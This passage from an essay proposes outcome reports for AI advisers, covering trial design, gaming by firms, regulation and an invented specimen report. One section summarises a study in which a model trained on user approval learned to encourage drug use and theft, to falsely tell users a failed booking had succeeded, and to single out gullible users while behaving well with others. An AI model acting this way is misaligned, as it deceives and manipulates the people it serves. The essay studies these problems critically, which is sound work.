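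*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Lawyers with an AI drafting tool wrote better drafts than those without it, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained most. At 90 days, everyone also reviewed and corrected sample patents without AI. The Signal reports that the lawyers who had been using the tool did better at this too, by 0.32 standard deviations. On average, then, three months with AI seems to have improved their skills.

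That gain went mainly to senior lawyers, who were ahead by 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers did not gain on average, and their scores varied more. Autor told Fortune that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

The finding about junior lawyers is much weaker than the headlines suggest. Only 24 of them took the test without AI, and just 7 of those were in the control group, according to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With 17 people in one group and 7 in the other, the standard error of the difference is roughly

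$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{17}+\tfrac{1}{7}}\approx 0.45$$

standard deviations, which gives a margin of about 0.9 either way. The data therefore can't rule out that juniors gained as much as seniors, or that they lost skill.

Nordqvist (2026) adds in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the attorneys who scored the work didn't know who had used AI, but that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study. Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and employs six of the seven researchers. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI group was twice the size of the control group partly because of Google's "product user acquisition goals".

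When users become dependent on an adviser, measuring its benefit by taking it away can overstate that benefit. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 households that have never used a budgeting assistant pay all their bills on time. Among long-term users, 75 of every 100 do so with the assistant, but only 50 do if they lose it. A trial that withdrew the assistant from a random half of its long-term users would therefore show a benefit of 25 households per 100. Compared with households that never used it, the benefit is 15. The other 10 represent households that have lost the ability to manage alone, which is a harm caused by the assistant.

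Losing a skill harms someone only if she will need it again. Few people suffer from being unable to do long division, but a doctor whose AI system fails during a colonoscopy still has to find the growths. An outcome report could include a short test of skills that people will still need, taken without the adviser, and compare users' scores with those of people who have never used it.

### When the model has already gone

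Suppose a firm releases a new model every four months, and a publisher follows users for a year, then needs three months to obtain and analyse their records. By the time the results appear, the firm will have released three newer models. Someone who used the product throughout the year will also have had advice from three models, so the publisher can't attribute the result to any one of them.

A publisher can report on the product line instead of the model. The figure would cover everyone who started using an assistant in a given quarter, even if the firm later changed the model behind it. People already judge hospitals this way, although the staff change. Such a figure reflects how carefully a firm tests its updates and how quickly it corrects mistakes, practices that may outlast any one model.

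But a figure for the whole line can hide a bad release. If one model pushes an extra 6% of users into arrears during its four months and the other two do no harm, the annual figure may show only about 2%. A record also predicts results only if the firm keeps working the same way, and the fund tables show how easily a good record can fail to last.

A long-running holdout can supply the baseline for a product-line figure, but it becomes harder to justify over time. If the early results are good, the firm is withholding something useful from the holdout group, and if they are bad, it has a commercial reason to end the comparison. A publisher could limit both problems by recruiting a new holdout every year and setting each one's end date in advance.

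The publisher can only forecast the current model's long-term effects, which it can do with a surrogate index. It should label the result as a forecast and replace it with the real result a year later. If earlier forecasts have typically missed by £150, readers can treat a predicted benefit of £300 as roughly zero to £600. Past errors are a good guide as long as new models affect people in much the same ways as old ones. If earlier models only gave advice and a new one manages users' money directly, it could cause harm in a way that earlier forecasts didn't have to account for.

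### Incident reports and lawsuits

Firms can't wait for a year of follow-up to learn about severe harms. If an assistant encourages someone to kill himself, the firm needs to know that day, and one transcript may be enough to show what went wrong. Complaints, news reports and lawsuits can also reveal harms that nobody thought to include in an outcome report.

Complaints can't show how common a harm is. Moriarty's *DePuy ASR timeline*, compiled by a law firm, lists 12 complaints to the American regulator about the ASR replacement hip in 2006, 87 in 2007 and 239 in 2008. The twentyfold rise was an important warning, but it could reflect more patients, older implants or greater awareness as well as a higher risk. Many failures also never lead to a complaint. Implant registries could calculate a failure rate because they also recorded how many people had the implant and how often other implants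 failed.

The recent lawsuits against OpenAI have the same strengths and limits. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively presenting harmful products as safe, especially to parents. The complaints allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and delusions, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also mention poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. California and Oregon brought their own actions in November, and the Oregon Department of Justice (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, puts Oregon's at $2.035 billion.

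OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, will keep improving them, and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

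Neither side's evidence gives a rate of harm. The states describe cases without showing how many users were harmed or how those people would have fared otherwise. OpenAI's figures describe typical teenagers, not the exceptional ones in the allegations. The World Health Organization's estimates imply about 9 suicides a year for every 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no influence on anyone, and many of them would have talked to it beforehand. A list of such deaths can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number. The states may not need to show that, since they can argue that OpenAI misled people about known dangers, however often those dangers caused harm.

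Model changes also complicate the cases. AsiaOne reports that all the alleged incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

Once incident reports have identified a harm, researchers can study it without millions of participants. In a case-control study, they compare AI adviser use among people who have suffered the harm and similar people who have not. Suppose 30% of adults use an AI adviser, and using it doubles a risk of 1 in 100,000. About 46% of the people harmed will then be users (0.6/1.3). By the formula above, detecting the difference between 46% and 30% takes about 145 people in each group instead of 2.4 million. A country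 with 50 million adults would have several hundred cases a year.

The researchers would need to know who had used the adviser, which might mean asking families or obtaining records from the firm. They would also face severe selection bias. Despair may lead people to turn to a chatbot, so users could be overrepresented among the dead even if the chatbot did no harm, or had helped some users survive.

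## How could outcome reports be gamed, and what rules would keep them honest?

A firm can improve its outcome figures without helping anyone, for example by turning away hard cases, publishing only its best-looking version or losing touch with unhappy users. Rules that take effect before anyone knows the results can prevent most of this. An AI adviser can also influence what its users say about themselves, so a report needs some outcomes from records as well as surveys. Regulators have begun to ask firms how their customers fare, but none of the main schemes in force or under discussion requires a public comparison with a baseline.

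### Turning away hard cases

Surgeons could protect their published results by refusing risky patients, and an AI firm could do the same by changing one line of its assistant's instructions. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about their debts. Of the 800 with mild problems, 10% are in arrears a year later, and of the 200 with severe problems, 50% are, for a total of 180 people, or 18%. If the firm tells the assistant to send half of the severe cases to a charity and stops counting them, 130 of the remaining 900 are in arrears. The reported rate falls by a fifth, to 14.4%, although nobody is better off.

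The remedy is to count everyone from their first question about the problem, whatever the assistant replied. The firm's figure then returns to 18% if the charity does no better than the assistant would have done. If the charity cuts the share of people in arrears among those it receives from 50% to 40%, the figure falls to 17%, and the firm gets credit for a good referral. A rule that penalized every referral would encourage assistants to keep advising people they can't help.

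A firm could still discourage users with severe problems before they ask anything, through its prices, its advertising or a long sign-up form. The report should therefore show how severe users' problems were at the start. A sudden fall in severe cases would be a reason to check what the firm had changed.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Fund companies can open several funds privately and show the public only the successful ones. AI firms have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. Arena measures preferences rather than outcomes, but it shows how firms behave when a public score matters to them.

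*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. A firm could see each version's score and publish only the one it preferred. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

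Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was noise. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new people voted. Arena is right about the noise, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a firm that keeps the best of many scores benefits from noise. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of 21 points either way, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

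How much this matters depends on whether readers look at scores or ranks. On the scale such ratings use, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A model with a 17-point lead wins 52.4% of votes instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. But many models have similar scores, so 17 points can move a model up several places, and companies advertise their rankings. Both sides also have something at stake, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena has its reputation to defend.

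A firm may also test a different version from the one people get. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its high-scoring Llama 4 entry to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each firm to a few private versions at a time. But Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets firms test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release, and a firm that lists a model early must confirm in writing that it will release the same one. The new votes remove luck from the published score, but readers still can't see how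 many versions a firm tried.

A firm should have to register each version of its assistant before releasing it to users and publish a result for every version, including those it withdraws. A firm may adjust its assistant's instructions every day, so the register could soon have thousands of entries. The publisher could require a separate result only for versions that at least 1,000 people used, and combine the results for the rest into a single figure.

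### Losing unhappy users

Suppose a firm tries to contact 1,000 of its users and 1,000 people in a comparison group after a year. It reaches 700 users, 12% of whom are in arrears, and 800 people in the comparison group, 15% of whom are in arrears. The firm reports a benefit of 3 percentage points. But if 22% of the users it couldn't reach are in arrears, the overall rate among its users is also 15% (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 22), and the reported benefit disappears. Users who are behind on their bills may well be less willing to answer a call from the company that advised them.

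A publisher can work out how much the missing people could matter without guessing anything about them. If a share $m$ is missing and the rate among the rest is $r$, the true rate for the whole group must lie between

$$(1-m)\,r \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\,r+m.$$

Depending on whether none or all of the missing people are in arrears, the arrears rate is between 8.4% and 38.4% for the firm's users and between 12% and 32% for the comparison group. The adviser could therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 23.6 percentage points or raised it by as much as 26.4.

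Bounds this wide are useless for judging the adviser, but printing them gives the firm a strong reason to keep track of people. If only 3% of each group were missing, each rate would have a range of 3 percentage points. An independent organisation should do the follow-up, because a firm could easily try harder to reach its satisfied customers. The organisation should also use records such as credit files where it can, since these exist even for people who don't respond.

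### Choosing a flattering measure

A firm with five outcomes, three possible baselines and four follow-up dates can choose from 60 comparisons. Even if its adviser has no effect on users, at least one comparison may well show a statistically significant benefit by chance.

The publisher can prevent this by fixing one main outcome, one baseline and one date before anyone enrols, and using the same ones for competing advisers. Other results can appear below the main one.

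However, announcing the measure lets firms train their systems for it. Singh and colleagues found that adding data from Chatbot Arena to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble the leaderboard, with limited benefit on other tasks. A score can therefore rise much faster than general ability. Arena objects that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters.

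A debt assistant trained to reduce arrears after 90 days might tell everyone to make the minimum payment on day 89. To discourage this, the publisher could announce ten outcomes in advance, then always report the main one and two others drawn by lot after the follow-up ends. The firm couldn't choose which results to publish, and it would be risky to neglect any of the ten outcomes.

### When the adviser influences the answers

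An AI adviser, unlike a hip implant, can persuade users that it is working well before they fill in the outcome questionnaire. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it, because training a model on users' approval can produce such manipulation.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model behaved well at first in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rewarded it for doing so. It also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

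The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-style conversations easy to win over. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character, and gave them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no increase in either. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using another AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

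This experiment used an old model, and the researchers wrote the vulnerable users' descriptions to suggest that those users were gullible or dependent. It shows what training on approval can do, but it doesn't measure how often commercial assistants do it. Later work has found milder problems in other models. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models the same Reddit posts, presented either as someone else's story or as the user's own. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the story was the user's own, and more so when the context included the user's feelings. *The Company You Keep* (2026) cites research in which flattering AI also inflated people's views of themselves.

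Reassurance from an assistant could raise users' financial well-being scores, but the evidence is mixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that flattering, neutral and challenging AI had similar effects on how people felt. An established well-being scale may be harder to influence than a rating of the adviser, but a publisher shouldn't rely on that.

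The best protection is to include outcomes that the adviser can't improve just by persuading users they are better off, such as missed payments, total debt or emergency hospital admissions. These records also help check the survey. If one adviser's users report much more improvement than their credit files show, and a rival's users don't, the first adviser may be influencing its users' answers.

Records have weaknesses too. Doctors agree on the definition of a heart attack, but health records often contain the necessary details inconsistently or not at all (Marra, Franklin and Abernethy, 2024, *How should we think about monitoring the effect of AI-based tools*). Some records also depend on what the user does. An adviser that talks people out of seeing a doctor will reduce the number of diagnoses in their records, so deaths and emergency admissions are more reliable measures. Reports should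 include both arrears and total debt, because a new loan can clear the first while adding to the second.

Even when the records are perfect, harm to a small group may barely change the overall rate. If an adviser manipulates 2% of its users and raises their risk of arrears from 15% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points. To detect this, a publisher would have to look separately at people likely to be susceptible, and an auditor would have to read some of their conversations.

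### What firms have to report now

British financial regulation comes closest to requiring outcome reports. Under the Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, financial firms must monitor the outcomes their retail customers experience (FCA, *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*). They must also report every year on what they found and what they will do about it, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026). The regulator plans to rely on existing rules like these instead of writing new ones for AI, as Addleshaw Goddard explains, so the Duty applies to a bank's AI adviser as well as its human staff.

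The Duty does not require a baseline or publication, and the annual report goes to the firm's own board. It applies to financial firms, so a company that makes a general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside it, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their debts. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) notes that the FCA's July 2026 review found that some firms' monitoring plans did not clearly define good and poor outcomes or explain the thresholds between them.

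Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty*, a proposed voluntary standard for AI financial products, asks firms to measure users' financial well-being regularly on an established scale, such as the CFPB's, and to treat the score as a key measure of their own performance. Firms should also be able to show from their development records that they judge success mainly by users' financial outcomes, not by engagement or revenue. This would improve on most current practice, but a firm could meet these conditions with a rising score and no comparison group. Its users' scores might have risen without the assistant, or the assistant might have persuaded users to rate their well-being higher without improving their finances.

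The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment delayed the obligations for many of these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This monitoring mainly checks that a system still complies with the Act. It doesn't require providers to compare users with people who didn't use the system, and an ordinary debt-advice chatbot may not count as high-risk.

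U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The June draft of Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require an agent to avoid foreseeable harm to the user and keep a record of its actions that the user can see. Independent bodies could certify that agents meet these duties, but the draft would not require providers to report how their users fare. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that companies also report incidents to the Federal Trade Commission when an agent causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. These reports would reveal individual failures but not how common they are.

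American regulation of medical AI shows how little outcome evidence appears when nobody requires it. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and 12 to posted results. Three of the trials used a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness, as their main measure, while most of the others measured accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

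The true number is probably higher than three. The researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, which are unlikely to include trials that began after the device was cleared. Their automated search of published papers could also have missed some. Still, the gap is so large that a few dozen missed trials would hardly narrow it.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to register trials in advance and, after a device is cleared, to test its effect on patients in a study of at least 2,000 people. That would be a great improvement, but 2,000 people are far too few for studying uncommon outcomes such as treatment failure at Penda.

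### A specimen report

The following report is for Harbour, an invented debt-advice assistant. It follows the rules above and would fit on one page.

| | |
|---|---|
| Main finding | No clear difference in arrears after a year between Harbour's users and people referred to debt charities. Harbour's users owed about £310 less. Users who struggle to read a loan agreement were more likely to be in arrears. |
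| Who is counted | 24,000 of the 60,000 people who first asked Harbour about missed payments or unaffordable debts in January–March 2027. The other 36,000 declined follow-up. At the start, 35% of those counted and 41% of those who declined were in arrears. |
| Baseline | A page of links to free debt charities. 46% of this group used another AI adviser. |
| Method | Random assignment after consent: 20,000 people to Harbour and 4,000 to the baseline. Everyone is counted in their original group. |
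| Versions | Five registered, including two that Harbour withdrew. All are included. |
| Missing data | Credit and court records: 3% of each group. Survey at 12 months: 42% of Harbour's group and 50% of the baseline group. |
| Conflicts of interest | Harbour earns commission from two lenders and paid for this report. A university chosen by the regulator did the analysis. Harbour could correct factual errors but not delay publication. |

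The results table shows Harbour's group minus the baseline group, with 95% intervals in brackets. For arrears, debt and court judgments, a negative number means Harbour's group did better.

| Outcome and source | Baseline group at 12 months | Difference at 3 months | Difference at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In arrears (credit files); main outcome at 12 months | 28.6% | −2.5 points (−4.1 to −0.9) | −1.2 points (−2.8 to 0.4) |
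| Average debt, excluding mortgages (credit files) | £6,550 | −£90 (−£330 to £150) | −£310 (−£550 to −£70) |
| New court judgment for debt (court records) | 2.9% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) | 0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.8) |
| Met own goal, set at the start (survey) | 38% | 2.0 points (0.4 to 3.6) | 3.0 points (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Financial well-being score (survey) | 45.2 | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.5) |
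| In arrears: people already in arrears at the start | 50.5% | −4.0 points (−6.8 to −1.2) | −2.5 points (−5.4 to 0.4) |
| In arrears: people who struggle to read a loan agreement | 38% | 2.0 points (−2.9 to 6.9) | 6.0 points (1.2 to 10.8) |

The publisher chose arrears at 12 months as the main outcome before anyone enrolled. Harbour therefore can't lead with the fall in arrears after three months or the better well-being scores, though it would no doubt prefer to advertise one of those.

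The missing data affect some rows far more than others. If every missing person had the result least favourable to Harbour, its users would have 1.8 points more arrears at 12 months than the baseline group. If every missing person had the result most favourable to Harbour, its users would have 4.2 points less. The same calculation for people's own goals gives a range from 45 points worse to 47 points better, because so many people didn't answer the survey. A careful reader would therefore give the credit files much more weight than the survey.

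The last result is the most urgent. The publisher named both groups in advance, so it didn't choose this split from many because it looked worst, but the interval is wide and the true harm could be small. The next step would be a process audit, in which someone reads a sample of these users' conversations and checks whether Harbour was recommending loans from the lenders that pay it.

### Who should hold the data?

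To produce this report, someone has to link people's use of Harbour to their credit files. Each is sensitive by itself, and a combined record would be more so. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a system with access to several kinds of personal data can infer things people never disclosed, such as cognitive decline or financial distress. Data showing which users an adviser harms could also help a lender find people who are easy to exploit.

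Nobody needs to hold the whole record. The work could be divided like this:

1. Harbour gives each consenting user a random code. It sends the names and codes, but no conversations, to an independent linking body.
2. The linking body passes the names and codes to a credit agency, mixed with those of people who have never used Harbour, so that the agency can't tell who asked for debt advice.
3. The agency sends the analysts each code with the matching debts and missed payments, but no names.
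4. Harbour sends the analysts each user's code, group and starting condition. They discard the codes that don't match and compare the groups.

The analysts never see a name or a conversation, and Harbour never sees a credit file. But this means nobody can look up what the assistant told a particular person who later fell into arrears. To investigate a bad result, Harbour would have to review conversations with everyone in the affected group, or the analysts would have to ask some users for separate permission to read theirs.

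A university or national statistics office could do the analysis. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes the organisation's interest in testing agents and making their loyalty visible to ordinary users, so Consumer Reports would be a natural publisher. But it also develops its own products in this field, so someone else would have to report on those.

Privacy law could unintentionally block such a study. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would forbid an agent to share a user's data except as reasonably necessary to provide the service, and would not let users waive this duty through any form of consent. Under a literal reading, a provider might be unable to send data to researchers even when the user wants it to. Users could still request their own records and pass them on, but few would take the trouble. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow other uses of data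 with informed consent, which is a better rule for such studies.

Consent also limits what a report can show. In the specimen, 60% of the people who asked for help declined follow-up, and they were more likely to be in arrears already than those who agreed. Legislators could allow the linking body to include everyone and publish only totals, which would give a more accurate answer but take the decision away from users. Many people would reasonably object to that when the data concerns their debts or health.

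### Who pays, and who reads the results?

A trial needs about 3,500 people in each group to detect a 3-percentage-point fall in arrears from 28.6%. At the $60 to $65 per participant that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent on recruitment, recruiting 7,000 people would cost $420,000 to $455,000. A large AI firm could easily afford that, but it could bankrupt a start-up. Abulibdeh and colleagues say that investors in medical AI companies reward regulatory clearance much more than evidence of benefit, so a small firm that paid for a good trial might gain little from it.

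Firms could save money by sharing a comparison group. Ten separate trials would need 70,000 people, while comparing ten advisers with a single baseline group would need 38,500. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is building a similar shared system. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe a "testing sandbox" in which large online panels use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks, and a "metrics hub" that turns the results into regularly published indicators. Sponsors would share the cost, and organisations wouldn't have to expose their own data.

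FRAME's panels should reveal problems that benchmarks miss, such as people misreading answers or giving up. But participants do safe substitutes for high-stakes tasks, so the results won't show whether anyone's debts fell. FRAME is also still a plan, and organisations that sponsor the tests may have an interest in the results.

Another way to save money is to run full trials only when cheaper checks find something. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues propose this for medical AI in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. Hospitals would continuously monitor how a system performs and whether patients still seem to benefit, and certain warning signs would trigger a formal study of cause and effect. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA similarly lets smaller firms use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they find and deal with harm. A small AI adviser might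 track arrears and complaints every quarter and join a shared trial every few years. But cheap monitoring would miss harm that looks like ordinary bad luck, so firms that handle serious problems should still face an occasional trial chosen at random.

Most users will probably never read the report. Few cardiologists used New York's surgical results, and someone with an overdue bill is unlikely to study confidence intervals before opening a chatbot. Schwartz and Waters argue that even professional decision-makers can find technical scores more confusing than helpful, and need the gist of what a result means for them, so the specimen begins with its finding in plain words. But a clear warning may not change what people choose. In the research on flattering AI, most people chose it over more balanced systems, although the researchers hadn't tested whether warnings about the consequences would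 change their choice.

The report could still affect people who never see it. A council choosing an adviser for its residents could use it to compare products, and a bank could refuse to offer one that harms people who struggle with loan agreements. Harbour's engineers might be the report's most useful readers, since they could change the assistant for every user within days.
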